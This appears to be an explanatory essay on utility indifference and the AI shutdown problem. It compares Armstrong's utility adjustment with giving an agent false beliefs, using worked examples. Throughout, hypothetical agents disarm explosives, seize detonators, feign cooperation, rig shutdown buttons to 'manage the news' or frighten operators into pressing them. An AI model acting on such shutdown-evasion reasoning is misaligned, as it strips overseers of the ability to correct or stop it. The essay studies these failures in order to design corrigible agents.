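# Does utility indifference give an AI false beliefs about its shutdown, or only change what it wants?

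## The shutdown problem and two descriptions of an indifferent agent

Utility indifference adjusts what an artificial agent wants so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Armstrong (2010) put the method into mathematical form in *Utility indifference*, a short technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Such an agent behaves much as though nobody could switch it off, and readers have disagreed with Armstrong about whether it therefore believes something false. Armstrong holds that the agent knows it will be shut down and merely does not care. Critics reply that an agent which plans as though its shutdown will fail has, for practical purposes, a damaged belief.

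### Why agents resist shutdown

Suppose an agent packs crates in a warehouse. Its *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. Here the number is how many crates are in the loading bay by evening, and a full day's work yields 100. The engineers have a shutdown button, and the agent thinks there is a probability of one half that they will press it in the morning, before any packing starts. The agent compares its options by their *expected utility*, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0, or 50.

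*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) compares this option with two others: trying to prevent the button press and trying to cause it. Suppose that either attempt takes the time the agent needs to pack ten crates, and that trying to prevent the press lowers its probability to 0.1, while trying to cause it raises the probability to 0.9. Prevention then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90, or 81, which is by far the highest of the three. It would still be the best option if disabling the button took the time needed to pack 44 crates. The agent prefers prevention because it wants crates in the loading bay and packs none after a shutdown, not because it fears shutdown or values its own existence. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

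An obvious repair is to give shutdown some utility of its own, but the amount matters a great deal.

| Option | Chance of a press | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 0 | If shutdown is worth 200 | If shutdown is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Prevent the press | 0.1 | 81 | 101 | 91 |
| Cause the press | 0.9 | 9 | 189 | 99 |

If shutdown is worth 200 to the agent, it does best by provoking the engineers. If shutdown is worth 100, the same as a full working day, the agent leaves the button alone. Any value between 77.5 and 102.5 would also work, but only because the agent loses utility by interfering. If it lost nothing, only 100 would work. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that, in general, an agent will give up utility to prevent shutdown if shutdown is worth too little, and to cause shutdown if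 it is worth too much. Too high a value may be the more alarming mistake, because an agent that wants the button pressed and cannot reach it might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

### The five requirements

Armstrong was a co-author of *Corrigibility*, which gave the shutdown problem the form in which later writers discuss it. The programmers have a first attempt at specifying the agent's goal, which they do not fully trust, and they have a button. They want a utility function under which the following hold:

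1. The agent has reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself, or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. It has reason to build other agents, its own successors included, only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The fifth requirement rules out the easy solution of building an agent that does nothing, which would cause its programmers few problems with the button.

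The entry *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code is not enough. An agent that later gains the ability to modify itself would remove the routine, and might try to hide that it had done so. Soares and colleagues think penalties for tampering are little better. An agent with a motive to resist will search for forms of resistance that the penalty does not cover, and they think it unwise to run such a search at all, even if it is expected to fail. They would prefer an agent that never develops the motive.

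A fixed utility for shutdown removes the motive only while the agent's prospects stay the same. *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. In the warehouse, a new conveyor might raise a day's output from 100 crates to 300. With shutdown still worth 100, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 200 and preventing shutdown has 271, so the agent goes back to guarding its button. The utility of shutdown has to change with the utility the agent could expect from carrying on, and Armstrong's method makes it do so.

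Even so, Soares and colleagues found that their version of the method did not meet all five requirements, and they knew of no other that did. Ten years later, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposed training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one.

### The observer and the detonator

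Armstrong's report begins with a more violent kind of shutdown. An AI's makers do not entirely understand its motives. They hope it will cooperate, but someone is ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first hint of defection. A sufficiently capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligent AI.

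If the AI does not care whether the explosives go off but is otherwise unchanged, it may still defect, because indifference does not make it well disposed. But a plan that doesn't involve seizing the detonator is simpler and less likely to fail, so the AI will most likely leave it alone, and the observer will be able to use it. Armstrong wrote in a later post, *The germ of an idea*, that an intelligent adversary normally adapts to countermeasures, but that the example had seemed to show that indifference might stop it from adapting to one of them.

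The AI's makers could get this result by setting the utility of destruction equal to the utility of successful defection, if they knew the latter. But if they knew that, they would do better to make defection worthless to the AI. Armstrong avoids this difficulty by choosing a single chance event, such as a quantum measurement in the detonator, that will almost certainly set off the explosives but has a small chance of failing to. The method then adjusts the utility of the outcomes in which the explosives go off so that, on average, the AI values them as much as the outcomes in which everything went the same way up to that moment but the explosives failed. The makers can do this without understanding anything else about the AI's goals.

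Armstrong put numbers on the idea in an online exchange with a sceptic, *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*. An AI wants paperclips. If it misbehaves openly it makes 1,000 before its operators trigger the explosives, and it would make another two if they failed to go off. If it pretends to behave it makes 999 and later two more. Removing the explosives before it misbehaves carries a 50 per cent chance of costing it one paperclip. To an indifferent AI the three plans are worth:

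- 1,002 for misbehaving and leaving the explosives in place
- 1,001 for pretending to behave
- 1,001.5 for misbehaving after it has removed the explosives

The indifferent agent chooses the first plan, and its operators see what it is doing and blow it up. An ordinary paperclip maximiser that was sure the explosives would work would value that plan at 1,000, so it would remove the explosives instead.

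The sceptic still thought the method rewarded the AI for being destroyed. Suppose the AI earns 10 points for curing cancer and has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, but would have a 90 per cent chance of provoking its operators into destroying it if it tried. If destruction also earns 10 points, provoking them has an expected value of 9 points and research only 8. Armstrong answered that destruction earns whatever the AI would have expected had the explosives failed, which here is 8. The AI therefore has no reason to provoke them, provided that the operators' decision is unrelated to whether cancer is curable.

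A more damaging objection came up in the comments on Armstrong's 2010 post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. The observer with the detonator is rarely the only safeguard. An AI that discounted the explosives would still have reason to avoid alarming the observer, who might call the power station, so it would appear cooperative until it was strong enough to survive the other safeguards. Armstrong granted that the explosives might then make little difference, though he thought they might still make some if the AI spent time on the other safeguards first. He had come to prefer other uses for the method, such as making a question-answering AI indifferent to whether anyone ever reads its answers.

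### What the agent knows

In the comments on the 2010 post, one reader proposed leaving the AI's utility function alone and instead changing its starting probabilities, so that it gives no chance at all to the explosives going off. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect, but objected that it meant "making the AI believe impossible things". The reader explained that the suggestion came from trying to make sense of Armstrong's AI, which they could do only by picturing it acting as if it were certain that the explosives would fail, and Armstrong replied "Yes" to this.

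In this report, the *indifferent agent* has true beliefs about its shutdown and an adjusted utility function, while the *misinformed agent* has its original utility function and assigns zero probability to its shutdown.

The two descriptions got mixed up in 2011, when people discussed the report on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. A reader suggested that an AI which did not mind blowing up might as well blow itself up. Armstrong answered that the AI would assume that every attempt to blow it up in that particular way would fail. He then corrected himself: "Or rather, it will behave as if it believed that attempt will fail." The reader did not see why belief was involved at all. If the method sets the utility of a successful explosion equal to the expected utility of an unsuccessful one, the AI can be fully aware of what the humans are doing and not mind.

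Armstrong agreed that the AI "knows full well". By the comparison, he meant that the adjusted AI behaves as the unadjusted AI would if it believed that the detonator could never trigger. Nobody has deceived the adjusted AI into believing this. Another participant in the discussion said more bluntly that the method was equivalent to having the AI give its own death zero probability.

Much the same thing happened in the exchange about paperclips, where Armstrong offered, as a "less correct but more intuitive" wording, that the AI acts as if it doesn't believe the explosives will work. The sceptic objected that changing what an AI wants is different from changing what it expects, and suspected Armstrong of intending the second. Armstrong replied that the method is entirely about the utility function. He eventually added a general notice to one of his posts, *AI caught by a module that counterfactually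 doesn’t exist*, saying that wherever he writes that an AI believes something false, this is shorthand for using utility indifference to get the effect of the belief without giving the AI the belief.

The notice makes Armstrong's meaning clear, but a critic can accept it and still object to the method. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, say that his version of it "still incentivizes agents to act as if they have incorrect beliefs". They count this against it because such agents may take bad gambles. Armstrong had used nearly the same words in 2011 to explain how the method works.

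### Three separate questions

The argument conflates three questions: what the agent believes, how it chooses, and whether the difference between the two descriptions matters to the people who must shut it down. These are best answered separately, because answering one does not settle the others.

The definitions largely settle what the agent believes. If the warehouse agent is indifferent, it still assigns a probability of 0.5 to a press, and if it is misinformed, it assigns zero. Armstrong is right about the agent he describes, but an engineer would have to find out whether a particular machine fits his description.

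The engineers may see only the agent's choices, and either agent will decline to spend ten crates' worth of time on the button. In his 2015 post *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong calls false beliefs dangerous and recommends changing utilities instead. A reader asked him in the comments for a single case in which the two changes lead to different outcomes. Armstrong's first answers were tentative. He admitted that the proposals he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs had all seemed to fail, "so this felt safer". The reader thought it very unlikely that one design could be safe and the other dangerous if they did the same thing in every case.

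One contributor to the 2011 discussion pointed out that an indifferent AI might start flying aircraft or operating a nuclear plant even when it knew that its operators were about to destroy it, because it values the plan as though it would survive to complete it. Its accurate beliefs would not protect the passengers. A misinformed AI would take off too, but Armstrong had raised a further risk in 2010. Such an AI might work out that humans had tampered with its probabilities, and why. Since it would still prefer the explosives not to go off, it might act to restore the original probabilities.

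## Changing the utilities or changing the probabilities: the two constructions compared

The changes that produce an indifferent agent and a misinformed agent are both short enough to write out in full. Under certain conditions, the two agents make the same choices until shutdown.

### Armstrong's change to the utilities

Both constructions need an exactly defined event for the agent to disregard. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that "the button would never be pushed" is a complicated idea and hard to define in basic terms. He instead imagined a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire. A random device on the wire, like the quantum measurement in the detonator, almost always lets the signal through but may block it. The makers then need to define only what the device does.

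Let X be the device's result. If X = 1, which has probability p, the signal gets through and the agent shuts down. If X = 0, the device blocks the signal and the agent carries on. In his 2010 report, Armstrong takes a *world* to be a complete course of events, and the agent's utility function u gives each world a number. The change to u has three steps:

1. Take all the worlds in which the signal reaches the device, and sort them into groups. Two worlds belong to the same group if their histories are identical up to X.
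2. Divide each group E into E₁, the worlds where the signal gets through, and E₀, the worlds where the device blocks it. Work out the average utility of each part, weighting worlds by their probabilities, and call the averages U(E₁) and U(E₀).
3. Give every world in E₁ the new utility u − U(E₁) + U(E₀). Leave all other worlds as they were.

The amount added, U(E₀) − U(E₁), is the *compensation term*. It offsets whatever the agent could expect to lose by shutting down at that point in that history.

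Armstrong's first formula used one average for all the worlds with X = 1 and another for all those with X = 0, without dividing them into groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could end the AI's indifference. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of having a backup copy, and the device has a 50% chance of letting through the signal that destroys the AI. The AI values every outcome at 2, except destruction without a backup, which it values at 0. Destruction is worth 1 on average and survival 2, so the formula adds 1 to both kinds of destruction. This works until the AI finds out whether it has a backup. If it has none, destruction is now worth 1 to it and survival 2, so it has a motive to disarm the explosives. If it has one, destruction is worth 3, so it has a motive to set them off.

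Sorting worlds by history separates those with a backup from those without, and destruction has a value of 2 in both groups. *Utility vs Probability* attributes all the complexity of the method to the need to sort worlds this way. Armstrong's example there is an AI that is indifferent to how a coin lands until someone it dislikes bets on the coin.

A world's history includes events that the agent has not observed. One critic of the 2010 proposal missed this and thought he could exploit the method. He imagined an agent that can play a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of gaining 99 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 1, so playing is worth 0. The agent arranges for someone to kill it if it loses, and observes nothing until after the draw and any killing. If a group contained all the worlds that look the same to the agent, every survivor in the group would be a winner. The method would then value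 death at 99 as well, so the scheme would be worth 99. But an agent whose detonator goes off because it lost the lottery has lost in E₀ as well as in E₁. Its death is therefore worth −1, the same as surviving with a losing ticket, and the scheme is worth 0. The critic accepted this answer.

### Why the probability of shutdown stops mattering

Armstrong proved that an agent with the new utility function makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p.

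Every world in E₁ has moved by the same amount, so the average utility of E₁ is now U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀). Nothing in E₀ has moved, so its average is still U(E₀). The whole group therefore has an expected utility of

p × U(E₀) + (1 − p) × U(E₀) = U(E₀),

and p has dropped out.

Nothing the agent learns before X happens can favour E₁ over E₀ within a group, because the two have exactly the same history up to that point. An observation rules out either the whole group or none of it, so the two averages stay equal until the device gives its result. To value an option, the agent adds up the values of the groups the option might lead to, each multiplied by the group's probability, together with any worlds in which no signal reaches the device. None of these terms contains p, so p cannot affect which option the agent ranks highest.

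An agent cannot be expected to tell apart every possible history of the world, and a further result in the 2010 report means that it need not. If p is the same for every group, the agent can merge groups that it cannot yet distinguish and calculate one compensation term for all of them. When it later learns to distinguish them, it can calculate separate terms without making the earlier sums wrong. (The printed proof has p − 1 where it needs 1 − p, and an inverted ratio, but the factor in question cancels out.)

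The makers can also use this as a rough check, even if they have only a crude version of the AI's utility function. They can pick any set of histories they can recognise and see whether the AI values the device's two results equally across that set. If it does not, the adjustment has stopped working.

### The change to the probabilities

The reader who suggested changing the AI's starting probabilities in 2010 wrote the change as a formula. Every world with X = 1 gets probability zero. Every world with X = 0 has its probability multiplied by

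P(the signal reaches the device) ÷ P(the signal reaches the device and the device blocks it),

so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The utility function stays as it was.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that anyone will press the button, and that the device lets the signal through 99 times in 100. The change then has this effect:

| Course of events | Original probability | After the change |
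|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone presses it and the signal gets through | 0.495 | 0 |
| Someone presses it and the device blocks the signal | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The agent still thinks a press is as likely as not, but is now certain that a press will fail. The probability of a press stays the same because only the worlds in which the signal reaches the device are scaled up. If the makers deleted the middle row and scaled up both of the others, the agent's probability that nobody presses the button would rise from 0.5 to about 0.99, giving it a second, unintended false belief.

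In the comments on *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong worried that changing one probability requires changing many others to match, such as the probability of the event given some evidence, or of the event together with another. A reader answered that the normal procedure already does this, because it rescales the probabilities of whole worlds, as the formula above does, and the agent calculates all its other probabilities from those.

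If p is the same for every group, the two agents choose alike because both count each group as P(E) × U(E₀). The worlds in E₀ originally had a probability of P(E) × (1 − p). Changing the probabilities divides this by 1 − p, leaving P(E), so the misinformed agent thinks the whole group consists of E₀. The indifferent agent reaches the same total because it values E₁ as highly as E₀.

### The explosives, worked both ways

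Suppose an AI's operators have already pressed the button, and the explosives will go off with probability 0.99 unless the AI intervenes. The AI assigns a utility of 10 to carrying out its plan and 0 to being destroyed. Disarming the explosives first would certainly work but would lower its utility by 2.

| | Unmodified agent | Indifferent agent | Misinformed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an explosion if it leaves the explosives alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
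| Utility of destruction | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected utility of leaving them alone | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected utility of disarming them | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Choice | Disarm | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The unmodified agent's value of 0.1 comes from its 1 per cent chance of getting 10. For the indifferent agent, U(E₁) is 0 and U(E₀) is 10, so the compensation term raises the value of destruction from 0 to 10, and leaving the explosives alone is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10. The misinformed agent still values destruction at 0 but assigns it a probability of 0. If both modified agents honestly reported the probability of an explosion, the indifferent agent would say 0.99 and the misinformed agent 0.

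The two constructions also fail in the same way. If an AI built either way could disarm the detonator without losing any utility, it would value both options at 10, and its choice would depend on how it breaks ties. If the detonator's parts were also worth 1 to it as raw material, and it could take them without losing any utility, it would value dismantling the detonator at 11 and would dismantle it. Armstrong warned in 2015 that an indifferent AI may take the button apart when it needs materials, and that its makers will need other measures to protect the button.

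The direction of the change matters too. The method sets the utility of destruction equal to that of survival. If the makers had mistakenly set the utility of survival equal to that of destruction instead, leaving the explosives alone would be worth 0 and disarming them would be worth 8. Armstrong notes that an AI changed this way behaves as if its shutdown always worked.

### Multiplying a utility instead of a probability

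The match between the two constructions is a special case of a more general match between utilities and probabilities. In an expected utility, each outcome's utility is multiplied by its probability, so doubling either has the same effect on the product. *Utility vs Probability* uses this to imitate any change in the odds of an event that the AI cannot influence.

Suppose the warehouse agent is deciding whether to cover some crates outside, and the chance of rain is 0.2. Covering the crates saves 30 of them if it rains and wastes the time needed to pack 10 if it doesn't. On average the agent loses 2 crates by covering them (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2), so it leaves them uncovered.

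Its makers would like it to be more cautious. They could double the odds it gives to rain, from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises the probability to one third. Covering the crates then gains 3.33. Or they could leave the forecast alone and double every utility in the rainy worlds, which makes the gain 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10, or 4. The two gains differ only by a factor of 1.2, which comes from making the new probabilities add up to 1. That factor is the same for every option, so it never changes which one the agent prefers.

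The extreme case is to multiply the rainy utilities by zero instead of two. Covering the crates then has an expected loss of 8, compared with 10 for an agent that is certain it won't rain. Again the two figures differ only by a constant factor, and neither agent will ever cover its crates.

A milder change in belief may not last as long as the change in utility that imitates it. Makers might give an agent a starting belief that a fair coin lands heads two times in three. After watching enough throws, the agent will conclude that the coin is fair. An agent that instead values the heads outcomes twice as much will keep betting as if heads had a probability of two thirds, however many throws it watches. Complete disbelief does not wear off with evidence, because learning from evidence means multiplying probabilities, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

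All this assumes that the agent has no control over the weather. If it had some, the choice of which outcome has zero utility would also matter. Doubling turns a utility of 5 into 10 and a utility of −5 into −10, so the agent could come to like or hate rain depending on that choice. Adding the right constant to the utilities of the rainy worlds removes the preference, but that constant depends on how well the agent expects to do in each case, and so on its own probabilities. Armstrong concludes that nobody can set it from outside by simple multiplication. For shutdown, the compensation term therefore has to come from the agent's own forecasts, even though its purpose is to change only what the agent wants.

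### What the equivalence depends on

The indifferent agent matches the misinformed agent only if X is independent of everything that happened before it. Without this independence, the match would fail, because the misinformed agent's new probabilities would depend on which histories tend to end in a shutdown. Armstrong's proof that p makes no difference doesn't require independence, because it treats each group separately.

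Suppose the detonator runs on the warehouse's mains supply, which is equally likely to be live or dead. The explosives go off with probability 0.99 if the mains is live and cannot go off if it is dead. The button has been pressed, and the agent must choose how to move its crates before it knows whether the explosives will work. Using an electric conveyor is worth 10 if the mains is live and nothing if it is dead. Carrying the crates by hand is worth 4 in either case.

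The indifferent agent gives the mains an even chance of being live and does not mind being blown up, so it values the conveyor at 5 and switches it on. The misinformed agent is certain that there will be no explosion. Only about one in a hundred worlds without an explosion has live mains, so this false belief also makes the agent underestimate the chance that the mains are live. It values the conveyor at about 0.1 and carries the crates by hand. A button that people press in response to the agent's conduct also breaks the condition, because the press then depends on what happened earlier.

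This is one reason Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X in 2010. Its probability is constant, and no earlier event indicates its outcome. He preferred it to an ordinary coin toss, or to something uncertain only because the agent doesn't know it, though he thought a coin toss in a chaotic environment might do.

The other requirement is that the agent must never become certain of a shutdown before it happens. If the agent inspected the device and found that it could not possibly block the signal, every world in E₀ would have zero probability, and calculating U(E₀) would mean dividing zero by zero. The agent's behavior would then depend on how the programmers had written the software, which Armstrong counted as an extra point of possible failure. The same evidence would also make the misinformed agent divide by zero, because it would have to update on something to which it had assigned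 zero probability.

One of Armstrong's 2015 versions pairs each world in which the signal gets through with a twin that differs only in the device's result, and copies the twin's utility across, so it needs no averages. But he thought averaging over groups might be easier in practice. He still advised against making a block strictly impossible, because this might interfere with the AI's reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

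Even when both requirements hold, the equivalence covers only decisions that the agent makes before X. If the explosives go off and some part of the indifferent agent survives, it knows what has happened. The utilities of all the worlds in its group E₁ have shifted by the same amount, so it still ranks those worlds as it did originally and goes back to pursuing its old goal. The definition of the misinformed agent does not settle what that agent would do after an explosion, since it would have seen something it considered impossible.

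### Effective disbelief and the other uses of indifference

By 2017 researchers were using the word "indifference" for several different techniques, sometimes more than one in the same paper. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sorted them by what they are meant to achieve. He counted five methods serving three aims:

- *Event-dependent rewards*: the agent pursues one goal if an event happens and another if it doesn't, but has no motive to influence the event.
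- *Effective disbelief*: the agent behaves as if an event could never happen.
- *Seamless transition*: the agent pursues one goal wholeheartedly until a certain moment and then switches to another, without minding the switch beforehand.

Armstrong explains effective disbelief with a coin. If somebody will bet any sum on tails at any odds, they seem certain that the coin won't land heads. But they would bet the same way if their gains and losses didn't count whenever it landed heads.

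The resemblance extends to evidence about the coin. Suppose the coin has already landed and a witness, who is right nine times in ten, is about to announce the result. Someone who is sure of tails expects the witness to say "tails" with probability 0.9. Someone who merely discounts heads knows that the two announcements are equally likely. If the witness says "heads", however, there is only a 0.1 chance that the coin landed tails and the bets count, compared with 0.9 if the witness says "tails". This person therefore gives preparing for "heads" one-ninth as much weight as preparing for "tails", as the believer in tails does.

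Armstrong makes an agent behave as if an event were impossible by giving it the same fixed reward c whenever the event happens, and its ordinary reward otherwise. This is simpler than the 2010 method, which needs a compensation term for each history. It works only if the event is *unbiasable*, meaning that nothing the agent does can change the event's probability. Every option then has the same chance of earning c, so c gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. Armstrong assumes throughout that the agent knows and uses the true probabilities. In his framework, it is easy to define an agent that behaves as if it believed an event impossible, but hard even to say what holding that belief would mean.

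The makers would have to choose the event carefully, as the explosives example shows. If the event is "the explosives go off", the agent can prevent it by disarming them. With c at 0, the agent compares 0.1 with 8 and disarms them, as the unmodified agent does. If the event is instead "the device is in a state that would let a signal through", whether or not any signal arrives, the agent cannot affect it. Leaving the explosives alone is then worth 0.99c + 0.01 × 10 and disarming them is worth 0.99c + 0.01 × 8, so the agent leaves them alone whatever c is.

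An unbiasable event can still be connected with earlier events outside the agent's control. In such cases the agent with the fixed reward behaves like the misinformed agent, not the indifferent agent of 2010. In the warehouse with the unreliable mains, it too would carry its crates by hand, because the conveyor is useful only in worlds where its ordinary reward hardly ever counts. Two designs called indifference can therefore both leave the agent's beliefs true, yet make it act as if it held different false beliefs.

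Effective disbelief does not give an agent any reason to switch itself off. It stops the agent from guarding against the explosives, but the explosives have to do the rest. For a shutdown that the agent carries out itself, the relevant aim is seamless transition, and Armstrong had published a formula for it in 2015. When the agent receives a signal to exchange its goal u for a new goal v, its utility becomes

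v − (the v it expects if the change goes through) + (the u it would have expected had the device blocked the change).

Suppose the warehouse agent expects to pack 100 crates if the device blocks the signal. Its new goal is to power down, which it is certain it can do. It scores 1 for powering down and 0 for failing to. After the signal, powering down is worth 1 − 1 + 100, or 100, and failing is worth 99, so the agent has a reason to obey. Before the signal, it expects 100 whether or not its goal changes, so it has no reason to prevent the signal or to cause it.

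Disbelief is a side effect here. Until the signal arrives, the agent picks the action that would yield the most u if the device were to block the change permanently. It plans a full day's packing even when it knows that the engineers are about to press the button. Armstrong's 2017 account of seamless transitions has the same consequence, since the agent plans for its first goal as though it would pursue that goal to the end.

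That account also describes a weakness. An agent balanced perfectly between its two goals would be indifferent to deleting itself and handing over to another agent that would never switch goals. A small bias towards the second goal gives the agent a reason to keep the switch working, but also somewhat distorts how it pursues the first.

Event-dependent rewards need not involve disbelief. If the agent cannot bias the event, it can weigh its two goals by how likely each is to apply. If the event is a human decision, which the agent could influence, Armstrong offers two substitutes. In the first, the agent follows the instruction people would have given had it stayed inactive. In the second, people really decide, but the agent's rewards depend on two extremely rare quantum events, one that presses the button by itself and one that blocks it. The agent cannot tell whether a person or the quantum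 event pressed the button, so it obeys both, but it gains nothing by influencing the person.

Armstrong acknowledges a flaw in the version with the quantum events. If the events are equally likely and a person is about to press the button, the agent will devote half its efforts to preparing for the person to try and fail, even though it knows that the press will almost certainly succeed.

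## Which false belief the agent's choices resemble

An agent that prepares for people to press its button in vain is not making the same mistake as an agent that expects nobody to press it. Yet people describe both by saying that the agent acts as if it believed its shutdown would fail. That description fits at least four beliefs:

- *The press has no effect on the agent.* Someone may well press the button, but the agent will carry on.
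- *Nobody presses the button.* The agent treats this as something it has learned, and recalculates all its other probabilities to fit.
- *Something outside the normal course of events keeps the button up.* The agent draws no conclusion from this about what people wanted or what had happened earlier.
- *The chance of a press is fixed*, say at one in four, and nothing the agent does can change it.

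An indifferent agent holds none of these beliefs, but its choices may match any of them, depending on how its designers wrote the adjustment. Some of these agents leave their operators alone, but others have a reason to terrify them.

### One project and four beliefs

Suppose an agent is running a project that has a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth 0. The result comes in before the operators decide whether to press the shutdown button, and a later shutdown doesn't change it. If the agent leaves the operators alone, their decision doesn't depend on the result. The agent can instead give up 1 unit of value to arrange for a failure to frighten them, so that they press the button after 99% of failures and never after a success.

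The project succeeds half the time whether or not the agent frightens the operators. An agent that compares the two plans sensibly should value leaving them alone at 5 and frightening them at 4.

Armstrong's 2010 method gives these figures. It compensates the agent separately for each history, and by the time the signal reaches the device, the project has already succeeded or failed. If the project failed and the operators press the button, shutting down is worth −1, the same as carrying on would have been. A success is worth 9, and the average of the two is 4. The agent therefore chooses as if pressing the button had no effect on it.

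*Conditioning* on the button staying up gives a very different answer. Conditioning on an event means updating all probabilities as if one had learned that it happened, including the probabilities of its possible causes. Suppose the agent ran 1,000 such projects and frightened its operators after each failure. In 500 projects it would succeed, and nobody would press the button. In the 500 failures, the operators would press the button 495 times and leave it up 5 times. Learning that nobody pressed the button leaves 505 cases, of which 500 are successes. The agent therefore values the plan at 10 × 500/505 − 1, or about 8.9, and frightens its operators.

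An *intervention*, written do(), recalculates probabilities as if something had set the event from outside, so the event is no longer evidence about its usual causes. A silent fire alarm is evidence that there is no fire, but not if someone has cut its wires. If the agent imagines a force that holds the button up whatever the operators do, the button's position is not evidence about the project, and frightening the operators is worth 4 again.

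An agent that acts as if the chance of a button press were fixed still has to work out what else is true with and without a press. It can do this by conditioning or by intervention. The table uses a fixed chance of 0.25 and a shutdown goal that scores 0 under either plan.

| The agent acts as if | Leaving the operators alone | Frightening them after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A press had no effect on it | 5 | 4 |
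| It had learned that nobody presses the button | 5 | 8.9 |
| An outside force kept the button up | 5 | 4 |
| The chance of a press were 0.25, using conditioning | 3.75 | 6.7 |
| The chance of a press were 0.25, using intervention | 3.75 | 3 |

Only the agents that use conditioning frighten people. The agent that imagines an outside force does not, even though it also acts as if the button could never go down, so assigning too low a probability to a press is not enough to produce this behavior.

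The agent that expects a press to have no effect and the agent that imagines an outside force make the same choice here, but they can choose differently in other cases. If the button also turns off the warehouse lights, the first agent will prepare to work in the dark because it expects to keep running after a press, while the second will expect the lights to stay on because it imagines the button staying up.

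### The compensated utility function of 2015

Soares and colleagues studied a version of indifference that differs from Armstrong's in how it averages. In their model, the agent takes a first action, makes one observation that includes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It has a normal goal, with utility function U_N, and a shutdown goal, with utility function U_S. Its combined utility is

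- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if somebody does.

Here a is the first action and f(a) is the compensation term:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E stands for expected value, and the bar means "given". The first part of f(a) adds the value the agent could have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

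Given a press, the agent expects E[U_S | press; a] + f(a), and the two shutdown terms cancel. This leaves E[U_N | no press; a], which is also what it expects if nobody presses the button. Since the two cases have the same expected utility, the probability of a press drops out, and the first action is worth

E[U_N | no press; a].

The function gives the two cases equal value, but only by copying the value of one onto the other, so it does not weight them equally. If each case had a weight of one half, the ranking of first actions would depend partly on how well the agent could shut down. Under this function, nothing that happens after a press can change that ranking, however likely a press is. Soares and colleagues prove that, when choosing its first action, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes that nobody will press the button.

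The agent's choices resemble those of an agent with the false belief only until the button is pressed. Because f(a) depends only on the first action, it adds the same amount to the utility of every second action and cannot change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore takes the best action under its shutdown goal, which is to shut down. An agent that really gave the press a probability of zero would have no built-in guarantee of shutting down.

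This function values a shutdown differently from Armstrong's. If the agent has frightened its operators, they press the button only after the project has failed. Armstrong's method would then value shutdown at −1, because it bases the value on carrying on after the same failure. The 2015 function bases it on the average of all the cases in which nobody presses the button, nearly all of which are successes, so the agent expects about 8.9 from a shutdown that follows a failure.

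### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found this fault themselves and illustrated it with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It can also build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

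This is *managing the news*, which means making the press coincide with bad events so that those events look unlikely given no press. The arm has no effect on the coin. If the coin lands tails, the agent still doesn't get the 10 it wanted, but the compensation term rewards it as though the coin had landed heads.

The arm in this example is harmless, but the same reasoning can make very poor gambles look excellent. An agent could stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance, arrange for the button to be pressed if it lost, and value the gamble as highly as a certain win. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events went badly for it, so that its programmers would press the button.

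The reverse problem can also arise. If an arm would press the button when the coin landed *heads*, the agent would have a reason to remove the arm. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tend to shut the agent down when it receives what it regards as very good news, which would give the agent a reason to change the programmers. But the agent's goal is only a first attempt that nobody fully trusts, so news it regards as very good may be what should alarm them.

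Raising the chance of a press from zero to a fixed value weakens this effect but does not remove it. The Arbital entry describes an agent that always gives a weight of 0.75 to its normal goal, conditional on no press, and 0.25 to its shutdown goal, conditional on a press. Nothing the agent does can change these weights, so its makers hope it will leave the button alone.

Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which would be very bad for the agent's normal goal. The agent seizes the button and commits itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in the case where the button isn't pressed, and that case always has a weight of 0.75. The agent therefore acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had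 a 75% chance of winning. Under the 2015 function, it would act as if it were certain to win.

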